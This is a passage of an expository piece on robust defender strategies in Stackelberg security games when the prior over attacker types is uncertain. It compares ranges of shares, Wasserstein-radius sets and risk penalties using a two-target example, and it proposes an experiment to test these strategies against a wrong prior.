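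In the two-target example, the simplest set of priors is a range for the share of A-seekers. Suppose the defender believes the share is 0.2 but could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. Below *x* = 2/3, a higher share is always worse for the defender, so the worst prior is 0.3. The best response to it is still *x* = 0.2, which guarantees −3.1. If the range is instead 0.05 to 0.35, it includes the least favourable prior, and the best strategy is maximin. So with only two types, the strategy jumps directly from fully Bayesian to fully maximin. The range is mainly useful for checking whether the defender's doubts are large enough to change the strategy.

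A range of shares also leaves out attackers who aren't on the list. At *x* = 0.2, the B-seekers are exactly indifferent between the targets. If their reward at A were 2.1 instead of 2, they would strike A, and the defender would lose 8 on every attack, even though the prior had the right proportions. Ananthanarayanan and Kroer therefore measure how far apart two priors are by the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average change in the attackers' payoffs that turns one prior into the other. Other common distances compare only probabilities and ignore how similar two attackers are. The set *D* then contains every prior within a chosen radius of the defender's estimate.

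For example, suppose the estimate is 20% A-seekers and 80% B-seekers, changes in the two rewards are measured by straight-line distance, and the rewards stay between 2 and 8. At *x* = 0.4, a B-seeker's rewards must move by about 2.77 before the attacker prefers A. With a radius of 0.1, 0.1/2.77, or 3.6%, of all attackers switch to A under the worst prior. The share that strikes A then rises from 20% to 23.6%, and the expected loss rises from 2.80 to 2.94. Repeating the calculation for other coverages gives the best strategy for each radius.

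| Radius | Best coverage of A | Guaranteed payoff within the radius | Payoff if the estimate is right | Payoff if 80% are A-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −6.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | −2.60 | −2.50 | −6.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | −2.93 | −2.74 | −5.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | −3.17 | −2.96 | −4.64 |
| 1 | 0.667 | −3.33 | −3.33 | −3.33 |

This version does produce compromises. Even a radius of 0.01 raises the coverage from 0.2 to 0.25. The defender then loses 0.1 if the estimate is right, but the result no longer depends on a tie. At a radius of about 0.83 or more, the defender should use the maximin strategy, because under the worst prior a third of the attackers would strike A at any lower coverage. That is a fairly small radius for rewards that range from 2 to 8.

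The prior in the last column, which has the proportions reversed, is about 5.1 away from the estimate. This is far outside the smaller radii, and a strategy with a radius of 0.1 still loses 5.41 against it. A small radius protects against measurement errors, but a defender who might be wrong about what kind of attacker is coming needs a radius so large that the estimate is no longer useful.

When there are infinitely many possible payoffs, Ananthanarayanan and Kroer compute the strategy by first solving a mixed-integer program with the attackers in the estimate. For each of those attackers, they then search for changed payoffs that would do more damage than the program allowed for. They add any they find to the program and solve it again, repeating until the search finds none. The method for minimax regret also builds up a list of attackers, but here each search is a convex problem if the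 possible payoffs form a simple region, so a solver will find the worst case.

They tested the method on a game between an inspector and someone who may cheat. It finished in roughly five minutes or less with about 120 actions per player and two attackers in the estimate. The time grew exponentially with the number of attackers in the estimate, and six took several minutes even with only 28 actions per player. This is a weakness because an agency with a lot of data would want to include many attackers. Rangers with 2,352 recorded attacks would first have to group them into a few types. The experiments measure only running time, so they don't show how much the strategies earn when the prior is wrong.

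Few researchers seem to have built directly on this work for security games by November 2026, though several have used the same idea on related problems. *Strategic Decision-Making Under Uncertainty through Bi-Level Game Theory and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) applies it to a leader who minimises the cost of a whole system while followers minimise their own costs. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* uses it with poaching forecasts. Ananthanarayanan and Kroer suggested using the structure of security games to speed up their own algorithm, and that still looks like the obvious next step.

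*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* replaces the fixed set of priors with a penalty. In its main example, a player values an uncertain payoff at

min over *q* of [expected payoff under *q* + (1/κ) × sum over *u* of *q*(*u*) log(*q*(*u*)/*p*(*u*))],

so every alternative prior *q* counts, but those further from *p* count for less. A larger κ makes the player more cautious. In that paper the uncertainty concerns chance events and the players know the game, but a defender can apply the same formula to attacker types. With a prior of 0.2 in the two-target example, the best coverage is 2/3 − 0.046/κ once κ is above about 0.1. It is 0.44 at κ = 0.2 and 0.62 at κ = 1. The coverage therefore moves smoothly from the Bayesian strategy towards maximin, without the jump that a range of shares produces. The defender still has to choose κ, which has no more obvious value than the radius does.

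### How to test the criteria against a wrong prior

No published study seems to have deliberately used a wrong prior to compare the Bayesian, maximin, minimax-regret and distributionally robust strategies on the same games. The nearest is *Beyond Best Response* (2026), which studies defenders whose model of the attacker is wrong. It finds that errors in the estimates matter almost entirely when targets are equally attractive to the attacker. Such a tie also ruins the strategy of 0.2 in the example above. A strategy designed for an attacker who sometimes makes mistakes puts the guards in nearly the same places and is much less fragile. According to the paper, ties are especially common in computer networks, where many routers or workstations are practically identical. But the paper deals with a model of how the attacker chooses, and doesn't compare ways of handling a doubtful prior.

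A suitable experiment would give the defender a prior and use a separate distribution, the true population of attackers, only to score the strategies. The games should be small enough, perhaps ten targets and ten attacker types, for exact solvers to find the Bayesian strategy. Otherwise, the results would mix the effect of a bad prior with that of a bad approximation.

The errors in the prior should resemble those that experts make. Experts are overconfident, so one set of priors should have the right centre but too little spread, with the true spread up to about 2.4 times the stated one. Analysts may also assume that attackers want what the defender most fears to lose, so a second set should shift the attacker's rewards towards the defender's losses. A third set should have the right types in the wrong proportions, and a fourth should leave out a type. In each case the error, measured by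 the Wasserstein distance, should grow in steps from zero until maximin does better than the Bayesian strategy.

All the strategies would have to use the same information. The researchers should derive the intervals for maximin and minimax regret from the misstated prior by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the middle 90% of each distribution, and should choose the radius for the distributionally robust strategies on a separate set of games. Tuning the intervals or the radius on the final scores would repeat the weakness of the 2013 tests.

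For each strategy, the experiment should report the average payoff against the true population and the shortfall from a Bayesian defender with the correct prior. It should also report the worst result over all errors of a given size in the prior, since an average over games can hide a few very bad results. The most useful figure for an agency would be the size of error at which each robust strategy starts to beat the Bayesian one. Because the choice of games could determine which strategy does best, the experiment should include some games like the three-target game, where maximin guards the target at which a guard helps least, and some where a guard removes the whole loss.

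An agency can find the break-even point in its own game without waiting for such a study. For each strategy, it can calculate the payoff against every attacker type on its list. The expected payoff under any true prior is a weighted average of those payoffs, so the agency doesn't have to solve the game again. In the two-target example, the Bayesian strategy for a prior of 0.2 earns −8 against A-seekers and −1 against B-seekers, while maximin earns −3.33 against both, so the Bayesian strategy is better as long as A-seekers make up less than a third of attackers. An expert who can't say whether the share is 10% or 25% may still be confident that it is below a third.
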